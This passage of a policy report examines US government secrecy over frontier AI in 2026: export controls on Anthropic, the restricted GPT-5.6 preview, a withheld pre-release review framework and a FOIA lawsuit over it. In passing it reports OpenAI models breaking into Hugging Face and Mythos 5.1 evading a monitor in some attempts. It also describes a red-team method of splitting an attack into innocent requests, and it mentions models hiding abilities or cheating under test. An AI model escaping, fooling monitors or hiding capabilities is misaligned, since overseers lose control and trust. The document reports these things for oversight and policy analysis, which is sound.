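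Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to joint research. It would also send officials its threat intelligence reports, which describe misuse of its models, before publishing them. The promise gives officials no power to edit the reports, but it resembles the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers, some of whom doubted that a voluntary review would stay voluntary. Anthropic had just lost its main product for 18 days, so it may find it hard to ignore an official's request to leave something out.

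#### Objections to the process

Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet the government had not published any standard for approving models.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Magazine UK, contrasted the directive with controls on computer chips, which generally specify in advance what companies may not sell. Members of the House of Representatives told Lutnick in an 18 June letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, that the action seemed to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the rest of the industry.

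Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the procedure before Congress in July. He said that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the law, but a formal review might have brought in CAISI or the NSA, whose experts could have tested the claim about Fable 5 before hundreds of millions of people lost access to it.

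### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. The Information first reported the news. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which cited security concerns while they built a framework for testing new models.

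OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. In a memo reported by The Decoder, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In its public statement, OpenAI used milder language, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The two accounts differ on whether the government approves customers. Such approval would be a licensing system in practice, despite the executive order's disclaimer.

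OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company went along with it because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, and because it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

The request restricted use of the model but not publication of its test results. OpenAI published a system card with the preview, reporting that the model's most capable version, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested, and OpenAI judged that it did not cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Most independent researchers could not check these claims on the model until the preview ended.

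The government lifted the restriction on 8 July, and a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, set the general release for the next day. A White House official denied to Axios that the administration had approved anything, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, or with Lutnick's statement a week earlier about approving Fable 5. The official was correct in the narrow sense that OpenAI had received a request and could have refused. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose both of its newest models less than two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been obviously risky.

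### What happened to the system cards

There is no evidence that the US government delayed, cut or suppressed a system card in these three months. Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it released them. OpenAI published a card when it began its preview.

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best test, because Anthropic kept it up while the directive was in force and revised it on 25 June. The change log lists three corrections. Anthropic had written "low" instead of "very low" for alignment risk in the summary, left a broken link, and misdescribed how it graded one benchmark. None concerns the government's complaint, and the card still covered cyber capabilities, including the British institute's tests.

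OpenAI held back some evaluation results, promising an "expanded suite" once GPT-5.6 became generally available. The government's request to limit the release therefore probably delayed these results by about two weeks. OpenAI did not say that officials had asked it to delay them, and the preview's system card already included additional safety evaluations. But developers usually publish results when they release a model, so a government that can delay a release can also delay the results without classifying them.

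The change log and publication dates also cannot rule out an unannounced cut. If a company dropped a passage before publication at an official's request, readers would see only the finished card. Anthropic's promise to mark redactions covers its risk reports, and California's requirement to describe redactions is limited.

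## July to December 2026: The unpublished federal framework and the effort to see it

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models before release. On 3 August the White House said the agencies had met the deadline, but it did not publish the text. The public has learned about the framework from people who heard officials explain it to companies on 4 August, and from a lawsuit that made the government list the records it was withholding.

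### What officials told the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. Forlini called it the current draft and could not establish whether it was final.

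People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks and is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state of the art" or what counts as a national security risk. Its definition of a covered model may be broader than the executive order suggests, because the order's classified test is about hacking, while a national security risk could also include help with biological weapons.

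The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. But the exemption also covers American open models, and nobody can withdraw their weights once they are released.

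During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it and keep detailed access logs. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives officials a better idea of what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems they find.

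These accounts are consistent, but they come from unnamed people who mostly describe the same meetings. None of them describes the nondisclosure terms, which would determine what a company may publish about its own review.

### The decision not to publish

The White House official who announced that the framework was complete told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", but gave no reason for withholding the framework. The executive order does not require publication, and the White House did not respond when reporters asked for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Officials also reportedly told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

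Industry sources worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that researchers and American allies would also have to guess how it worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal AI rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

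In September the same group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Many smaller developers would probably never have a model to submit, because the framework exempts open models and seems likely to leave out less advanced ones. But those companies buy access to frontier models, and they could fall behind if officials let a competitor use a new model first. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

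### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, records identifying the companies involved, and records of the framework's legal authority.

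It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for reporting and fixing software flaws that the White House had launched on 14 July under the same executive order. The White House's short press release announcing it named no participating company.

The agencies had produced no records by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to order them to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026).

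Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought only what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It argued that the request was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials would have applied the unpublished rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It also compared the government with OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the break-in and outside evaluators had published their own analysis, but those evaluators could not know whether the government's review tested for the same kind of escape.

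The science office produced the first records in mid-September, 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the fact that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items:

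1. The text of the framework.
2. Records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.
3. Documents identifying the "trusted partners" who may use a covered model before its general release.
4. Records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. That agreement may have covered only what the agencies would search for and when they would answer, in which case they were still free to claim exemptions.

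Protect Democracy posted the office's letter and its index, which describes each withheld record and the grounds for withholding it. The table follows the account in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
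| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

#### What the list gives away

The 28 messages to AI companies are the most informative. They identify trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. It seems that developers sent customer lists and officials replied with the names they accepted. This is consistent with Sam Altman's statement in June that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, but harder to reconcile with the White House official's statement in July that companies needed no permission.

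The messages' dates suggest that clearing partners became a regular practice. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and more than a month before the framework existed. The latest is from 17 September, about ten weeks after the government lifted its limit on GPT-5.6.

The government pointed only to the draft executive order from May for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. If the search was complete, the agencies had no later record identifying the authority for either programme. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies gave companies no written terms or the search missed them.

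### The four exemptions

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government relied on the privileges for communications with the President, discussions before a decision, and legal advice. The last two fit the draft order well.

Neither the privilege for discussions nor the presidential privilege fits the framework well. The privilege for discussions covers the advice that leads to a policy, and the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use it to hide the rules they actually apply. The government might argue that the seven-page file of 31 July was still a draft, but the White House had said the framework was complete. The presidential privilege is stronger because it can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because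 officials had circulated it well beyond the President's advisers. Officials also took the AI framework beyond that circle when they went through it with several private companies.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information that the government gets from someone else, such as a developer's customer list. It is a weaker basis for withholding the government's own decision about which customers to accept, or names a company has already made public, as Anthropic did with some of its partners for Mythos Preview.

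Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which GOLD EAGLE depends. The Act protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with officials. But the government wrote the framework itself, and a list of approved customers is not obviously information about a cyber threat.

Exemption 1 covers information that an executive order allows officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign policy, and that they have properly classified. By claiming it, the government is asserting that at least part of the framework is classified. The cyber director's office wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", wording that matches none of the three standard classification levels.

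The claim contradicts what the public heard in August, when the White House official seemed to describe the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, and the text may always have contained some classified material, such as the threshold. But seven pages on how to volunteer for a review would normally include something harmless to disclose, and the government maintained that it could not separate out any part for release.

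Officials may instead have classified the framework after the briefing. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only case by case and under the direction of a senior official. Classifying it later would explain how they could discuss the text on 4 August with a group of companies, some of whose staff probably had no clearances. It might also prevent developers from describing terms they had already accepted.

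Courts consider an agency's refusal to release records afresh, read exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify itself, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. But in practice they defer heavily to officials on national security, so Exemption 1 is the claim most likely to keep the framework secret, even if the others fail. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December.

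### What outsiders still cannot work out

The day after the companies' briefing, the consultant Michelle De Mooy suggested judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer and a member of Congress could all find out what it covers, how long a review lasts, who gets early access, how to contest a decision and what the public will learn. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

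To plan a release, a developer needs to know before training ends whether the framework covers its model. The reported definition is too vague for a developer to determine this. The executive order lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies, but a private answer does not help other developers or show whether officials treat companies alike.

De Mooy also points out that the order sets a time limit of 30 days but does not specify when the count starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. She would let the developer release the model by default once the limit passes. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to identify a law that allowed this and explain their reasons.

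Trusted partners can repair their systems early and also gain a commercial advantage, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August. Independent safety researchers have no known way to apply for early access, which would let them test a developer's claims before millions of people start using the model.

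It is also unclear what a developer can do if it thinks officials are wrong. The scheme is voluntary, so it could refuse to take part, but what happened to Anthropic in June might deter it. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation and a right of appeal to a different authority. Without the explanation, an appeal would be little use, because the company would have to guess what the officials had found.

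Foreign governments also have reasons to ask what the framework says. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with them (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In August, the European Union declined to comment to Axios on whether it would get early access, and Britain did not reply. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 in September. If the framework discourages such sharing, American developers would lose one of their most experienced outside testers, and the public would lose the results that the institute publishes.

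### Licensing by another name

Conner mainly objects that the framework is voluntary only in name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so a request from officials now works like a legal requirement. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", although he and Conner usually want quite different things from AI policy.

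Conner fears that a president could use the secrecy to favour friends. In his hypothetical, officials give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, and nobody outside knows. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but the worry is fair. A federal court found in August that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and Protect Democracy's request cited a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes.

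He wants the government to keep some power over dangerous models. He thinks the executive branch may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, focuses on the classified test. The federation interprets the executive order as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be checking part of the department that sponsors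 them.

### The case for a secret threshold

The administration has not publicly explained why the threshold for hacking ability needs to be secret, but there are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A good test may use real, unfixed flaws in government systems, and publishing it would give attackers a list of targets. A foreign government could infer from the passing score alone which attacks the NSA thinks American defences can withstand.

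Developers who knew the threshold might also train a model to score just below it while leaving most of the dangerous ability intact. This would matter a good deal if Congress made the review compulsory. It matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because a company can avoid a review by not asking for one.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends the benchmark, but not its secrecy. It says a government test that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a stronger basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Developers have an interest in passing their own tests, so a test they neither wrote nor saw in advance could be a useful check on system cards, though outsiders would benefit only if they learned the result.

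De Mooy thinks the government can keep its methods secret and still publish a threshold, as it has done for decades with export controls. Those rules specified an encryption key length or a level of computer performance, so companies could see for themselves whether they needed a licence. The comparison is imperfect because a model's hacking ability, unlike the length of a key, can only be measured with a test, and people who have not seen the test cannot interpret its score.

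The closest equivalent to a key length is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy calls this measure a screen rather than a definition of risk, because better algorithms and cheap extra training can make a model more capable without pushing it over a computing threshold. A description in words might work better. For example, the government could announce that it reviews any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the test for that ability classified. Attackers would learn very little from the announcement, and developers would know roughly whether their models would be reviewed.

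None of these arguments justifies hiding the procedure. A hacker gains nothing from knowing when the 30 days begin or where a company can appeal. There is a stronger reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, because criminals might attack those companies to reach an unreleased model, but the criteria for choosing partners would be safe to publish.

### Bills and proposals to publish more

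Several bills introduced by late summer would change who has access to what information. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. According to De Mooy, it uses a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. That is a crude measure of danger, but it would be public in the law, unlike the classified threshold.

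The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident. Legislators would learn about problems that the administration might prefer to keep quiet, but notifying Congress would not by itself make those problems public.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would probably classify less than the NSA does, but CAISI is also civilian, and it reportedly paused its public reports in June because White House officials told it to, so the law itself would have to require publication. Conner regards the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI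 Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the rules he wants.

The outside proposals are more specific about publication. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, while the benchmark stays classified. Publishing the criteria would answer one complaint about favouritism but reveal nothing more about the models.

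De Mooy would go further and require the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Officials would also have to tell the public promptly whenever a review led to a restriction, and give a reason. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. She would still let the government classify specific technical findings. The public might learn, for example, that officials had held a model back for three weeks over its hacking ability, but would have to rely on the developer's system card for how well it could hack.

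## What each degree of secrecy does to system cards, outside testing and published research

Government secrecy over frontier AI can take four forms, from narrow to broad:

1. Secret test: the government hides only its own test and the threshold at which it treats a model as dangerous. Executive Order 14409 set up such a test for hacking.
2. Secret results: nobody may publish how well models perform in one risk area. Anthropic's unpublished nuclear results are the closest example.
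3. Secret methods: the government classifies a model's design, weights and training methods. Developers already guard these as trade secrets, but they can choose to show them to an outside tester.
4. Born-secret research: all research on what frontier models can do, and on how to make them more capable, is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Nobody may publish a finding until an official releases it.

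There is no public record of the United States classifying a commercial frontier model or a developer's own results from testing a model's hacking ability, and making AI research born secret would require a new law. The effects of these measures described below are therefore inferences from existing rules and from how developers and testers work today.

### One system card under each form of secrecy

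Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, three months after the executive order, and the card still has a full chapter on hacking. The November card for the next version keeps much the same sections, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews one by one. Secret government testing has not yet led Anthropic to remove a section from its cards.

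The table shows what would probably happen to each section of the September card. It assumes that hacking is the area with secret results.

| Section | Pages | Secret test | Secret hacking results | Secret methods | Born-secret research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, including training data | 3 | Survives | Survives | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Survives | Shrinks slightly | Shrinks | Vanishes |
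| Cyber capabilities and safeguards | 14 | Survives | Vanishes | Shrinks slightly | Vanishes |
| Responses to harmful requests | 18 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Shrinks |
| Safety as an agent | 13 | Survives | Shrinks | Survives | Shrinks |
| Alignment | 49 | Survives | Shrinks | Shrinks | Vanishes |
| Model welfare | 27 | Survives | Survives | Shrinks slightly | Shrinks |
| General capabilities | 40 | Survives | Shrinks | Survives | Vanishes |
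| Appendix | 5 or more | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives after review |

If the government's test is secret, Anthropic can still publish everything it measures itself, but readers cannot compare its judgment with the government's. Anthropic sorts hacking ability into two tiers. A Tier 1 model helps with known attack techniques but needs people to complete a large operation, while a Tier 2 model can run the whole operation and invent new attacks. Anthropic put the September model in Tier 1 and warned that it was "getting closer to Tier 2". The NSA might have called the same model a covered frontier model without readers knowing. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose when companies would start using the framework, so readers cannot assume that any given model went through it.

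Readers need to know a developer's thresholds even when its scores are public. Mowshowitz accepts that the November model does not cross Anthropic's second threshold for biological weapons, but complains that readers need to know what kind of higher score would have crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, so Mowshowitz could disagree with the company outright on that one. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

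If hacking results were classified, the system card would lose its cyber chapter. In that chapter, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in a version of Firefox, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Readers could not easily get these figures through their own testing. Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users. Fable 5.1, the product on general sale, passes requests that its filters flag as hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, so an outsider's test would mostly measure the older model.

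Officials would probably have to cut other chapters too. The alignment chapter covers hacking attempts beyond the assigned task, and the capabilities chapter includes long programming tests that could help an expert guess at hacking ability. Executive Order 13526 would allow these cuts under its rule on compilations of individually harmless facts.

A narrower rule could cover only the results of tests the government runs. The cyber chapter could still be published, because it contains Anthropic's own tests and tests by companies it hired. But readers would not know whether officials had found something worse.

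Keeping methods secret would leave much of the card intact, because Anthropic describes its training in only a few general paragraphs and test scores measure what a model does, not how it was built. The main losses would be in the alignment chapter, where Anthropic reports on searching its training records for signs that the model cheated, lied or knew that a grader was watching, and on examining the model's internal workings. This is some of the best evidence on whether a model behaves well only during tests. Anthropic would probably also stop publishing its remaining measures of how much AI speeds up its research.

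If research were born secret, Anthropic's staff would be creating secret data as they wrote the card, and they could publish nothing about the model's abilities until an official cleared it for release. The chapters on self-harm, child safety, political bias and model welfare might return after review because they reveal little about dangerous abilities. Anthropic released its next model by 11 November, so a ten-week review of the September card would have ended at about the time the card went out of date.

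### Who could still test the models

Outside testers can still run their own tests when a government test is secret. Other forms of secrecy would affect testers differently, depending on their nationality and how much access they need. The table also covers research papers.

| Tester or paper | Secret test | Secret hacking results | Secret methods | Born-secret research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government testers | Can test without knowing the US threshold | Can run their own tests if they have access to the model | Can send the model questions but not study its design | Shut out unless Washington agrees |
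| Nonprofits and companies without clearances | Can test | Must drop hacking or stop publishing on it | Lose internal data and some interviews | Shut out, and their own findings become secret |
| Academics | Can test released models | Cannot publish hacking scores | Can test released models from outside | Cannot publish without permission |
| Papers on training methods | Survive | Survive | Vanish if they describe a classified method | Vanish |
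| Safety papers that reveal capabilities | Survive | Shrink | Shrink | Vanish |
| Other safety papers | Survive | Survive | Mostly survive | Shrink |

METR's contribution to the September card shows how much an evaluator depends on a developer's cooperation. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to test the model through Anthropic's API, with its reasoning visible. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. If methods were secret, METR could still test the model, but it might lose the interview and some of the questionnaire answers. It might also lose access to the model's reasoning, because that can reveal how the developer trained the model.

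Keeping hacking results secret would most affect the companies Anthropic pays to attack its safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers produced one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Both other developers and criminals could learn from this method. Without clearances, Trajectory Labs' staff would probably have to stop this work or let officials decide who could read about it.

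Foreign testers can lose access even when nothing is classified, as they did under the export-control directive of June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute was also excluded from testing the September model. According to Mowshowitz, the November system card again has a section on the institute's tests, so the exclusion was not permanent.

American classification rules do not bind the British government. If the institute had access to a model, it could measure hacking ability with its own tools and publish the result, even if an American tester could not. The US government could ask Britain to keep quiet or stop the company from granting access. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argued that the June directive damaged the administration's plan to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. Either step would damage that plan further. Those countries would have even less reason to rely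 on models that their own experts could not examine.

Secrecy would probably end the deepest kinds of outside access first, because they reveal the most about a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and that the industry still has not agreed on how much is enough. A tester who can only ask a model questions may assess today's models well but fail to notice when a more capable model hides what it can do.

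Some outside checks require no access to the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent the documents were and whether outsiders could verify them, without testing the models. This work requires no clearance, but it is possible only while companies publish detailed cards.

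If research were born secret, people could also break the law by accident. A student who found that a chatbot could do something dangerous might have created secret information they had no right to possess, just as a person without a clearance can create secret nuclear data. Reporting the problem to the developer could be an offence unless the law allowed it.

### What researchers could still publish

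A classified government test has little direct effect on published papers. But researchers who worry about crossing an unpublished limit might drop a topic or ask officials for advice, as some cryptographers did when they could not tell which papers the export rules covered.

Keeping the results of hacking tests secret would break up an international research field. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a public test called ExploitGym with colleagues at other American universities, a German research institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its 869 tasks are based on real software flaws and test whether a model can turn each flaw into a working attack. Under secrecy, the researchers could still describe such a test but could not publish models' scores, and much of the test's value lies in comparing models.

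Safety research is hard to exempt from such a rule because many safety results also measure a dangerous ability. For example, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 could carry out a harmful action on a computer without a second model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts with its reasoning switched off and 13.9 per cent with it on. Other developers can use these figures to judge how far to trust similar monitors, but an attacker can also use them to estimate how often the model could get past one.

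Charnock and colleagues want developers to report more results of this kind. They suggest asking whether a company has tried, through prompts or extra training, to make its model consistently fool its monitors, and how the model scores on tests of whether people can follow its reasoning. If the government classified the results, developers could not publish even summaries of them, and outsiders would need clearances to see the details.

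Making methods secret would remove few papers by the leading companies, which already keep most of their technical advances to themselves. Universities and developers of open models still publish theirs. If the government classified a company's training method and a university team discovered it independently, the team could still publish, because ordinary classification does not cover work outside government control. If research were born secret, the team's own discovery would be secret too. This is the main legal difference between ordinary classification and born-secret research, and it would matter a good deal because several groups in the field often work on the same idea.

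### What silence tells a reader

Readers learn from what developers leave out as well as from what they publish. In an invented example, companies release 100 models, and 20 of them cross a danger threshold. Developers disclose 90 per cent of those crossings, or 18. The other 82 models come without a warning, and only 2 of them crossed the threshold. The chance that a model without a warning crossed it is therefore 2 in 82, or 2.4 per cent.

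If the government forbids developers to disclose that a model has crossed the line, all 100 models come without a warning. Twenty of them are still dangerous, so as far as a reader can tell, each model has a 20 per cent chance of having crossed the line. That is about eight times the risk for a model without a warning in the first case. A hospital willing to accept a 5 per cent risk could buy any of the 82 models without warnings in the first case, but none of the 100 in the second.

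The loss depends on how honest developers were before secrecy. If they had disclosed only half the crossings, 10 of the 90 models with no disclosed crossing would have been dangerous, or 11 per cent. Secrecy would then less than double that percentage.

Secrecy would also hurt the developers of the 80 harmless models, because customers could no longer tell their products from the dangerous ones. These developers would want to publish favorable results, as Anthropic does in the September card when it states that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the company's threshold for helping experts create new biological weapons. A reader who trusts the company learns more from that statement than from silence, but a ban on publishing any results in an area would block it too.

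The government's best answer is that officials could act on what they know. Suppose a secret review catches 18 of the 20 dangerous models and stops their release. The public then sees 82 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and the risk is 2.4 per cent again. Government permission would then be as good a sign of safety as disclosure was before. But people would have to trust that officials really catch nine in ten dangerous models, and secrecy would hide the evidence for it. Over time they would also lose the basis for their estimate that a fifth of models are dangerous, which could come only from published results.

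### Why redactions spread to harmless results

If a government tried to limit the loss by letting developers publish harmless results and black out only the dangerous ones, the redactions would defeat their purpose by showing which models had dangerous results. In the example, 80 models would have a published result and 20 would have a redacted one, so readers would know which 20 had crossed the threshold.

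To hide the crossings, developers would have to black out harmless results as well. If they added bars to 20 of the harmless models, there would be 40 bars and each would mean a 50 per cent chance of danger. If they blacked out all 80, the chance would fall to 20 per cent, which is what readers would have guessed without seeing any results. More generally, if developers redact a share *a* of the dangerous results and a share *b* of the harmless ones, the chance that a redacted result is dangerous is:

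0.2*a* ÷ (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

Redacting a result gives no clue about whether it is dangerous only if officials redact the same share of dangerous and harmless results. If they insist on redacting every dangerous result, they therefore have to redact every harmless one too to avoid giving such clues.

American agencies already follow this logic when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. That reply protects a secret only if they also give it when they have nothing to hide. Anthropic similarly publishes none of its nuclear results, whether a model does well or badly, so a missing result does not suggest that a particular model is dangerous. Neither Anthropic nor the government has given this as the reason for withholding the results, so the connection is an inference.

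Officials might have to redact more than test results, because a company's precautions can also reveal those results. Anthropic writes that it restricts Mythos 5.1's help with some biology research because of the model's advanced abilities in that field. If those abilities were secret, officials would have to hide the explanation, and perhaps the restriction itself. An unexplained delay in releasing a model would also suggest danger if only dangerous models had to wait for the government's 30-day review. To prevent that inference, officials would have to delay harmless models for just as long.

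A note about hidden evidence can reveal which way the evidence points. METR disclosed in the September card that a source it could not name had made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, so readers could tell that the evidence was at least somewhat reassuring. If the government let evaluators mention secret evidence only when it was reassuring, readers would learn to worry whenever an evaluator mentioned none.

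Companies want to advertise what their models can do, so they would resist broad cuts, which would slow the spread of redactions. Their existing practice of redacting harmless material for commercial reasons would also slow it, because it makes a single government redaction less conspicuous, especially when the stated reasons are vague. But that practice also makes it harder for the public to notice a redaction that hides a real danger.

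### When secrecy conflicts with other duties

#### A state law that requires publication

California's SB 53 has exceptions for national security and federal law that would mostly excuse a developer required to keep the results of a model's hacking tests secret. The developer could release the model with a report that marks where those results were removed. Even if almost everything were secret, the developer could formally comply by publishing a mostly redacted report.

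A developer that withholds classified findings could still break the law through what it publishes, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it knew that a model had crossed a risk threshold but had to keep that secret, describing the overall risk as low might breach that rule. It could leave out the rating, but regular readers would notice. The duty to keep the unredacted text for five years could also be hard to meet, since a company needs government-approved storage to hold classified material.

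The exception for redactions applies to documents that developers publish, so it may not cover the quarterly summaries, which go only to state officials. If federal law made it a crime to show the information in a summary to an official who lacks a clearance, that law would override the state requirement and excuse the developer. New York's incident reports could raise the same problem.

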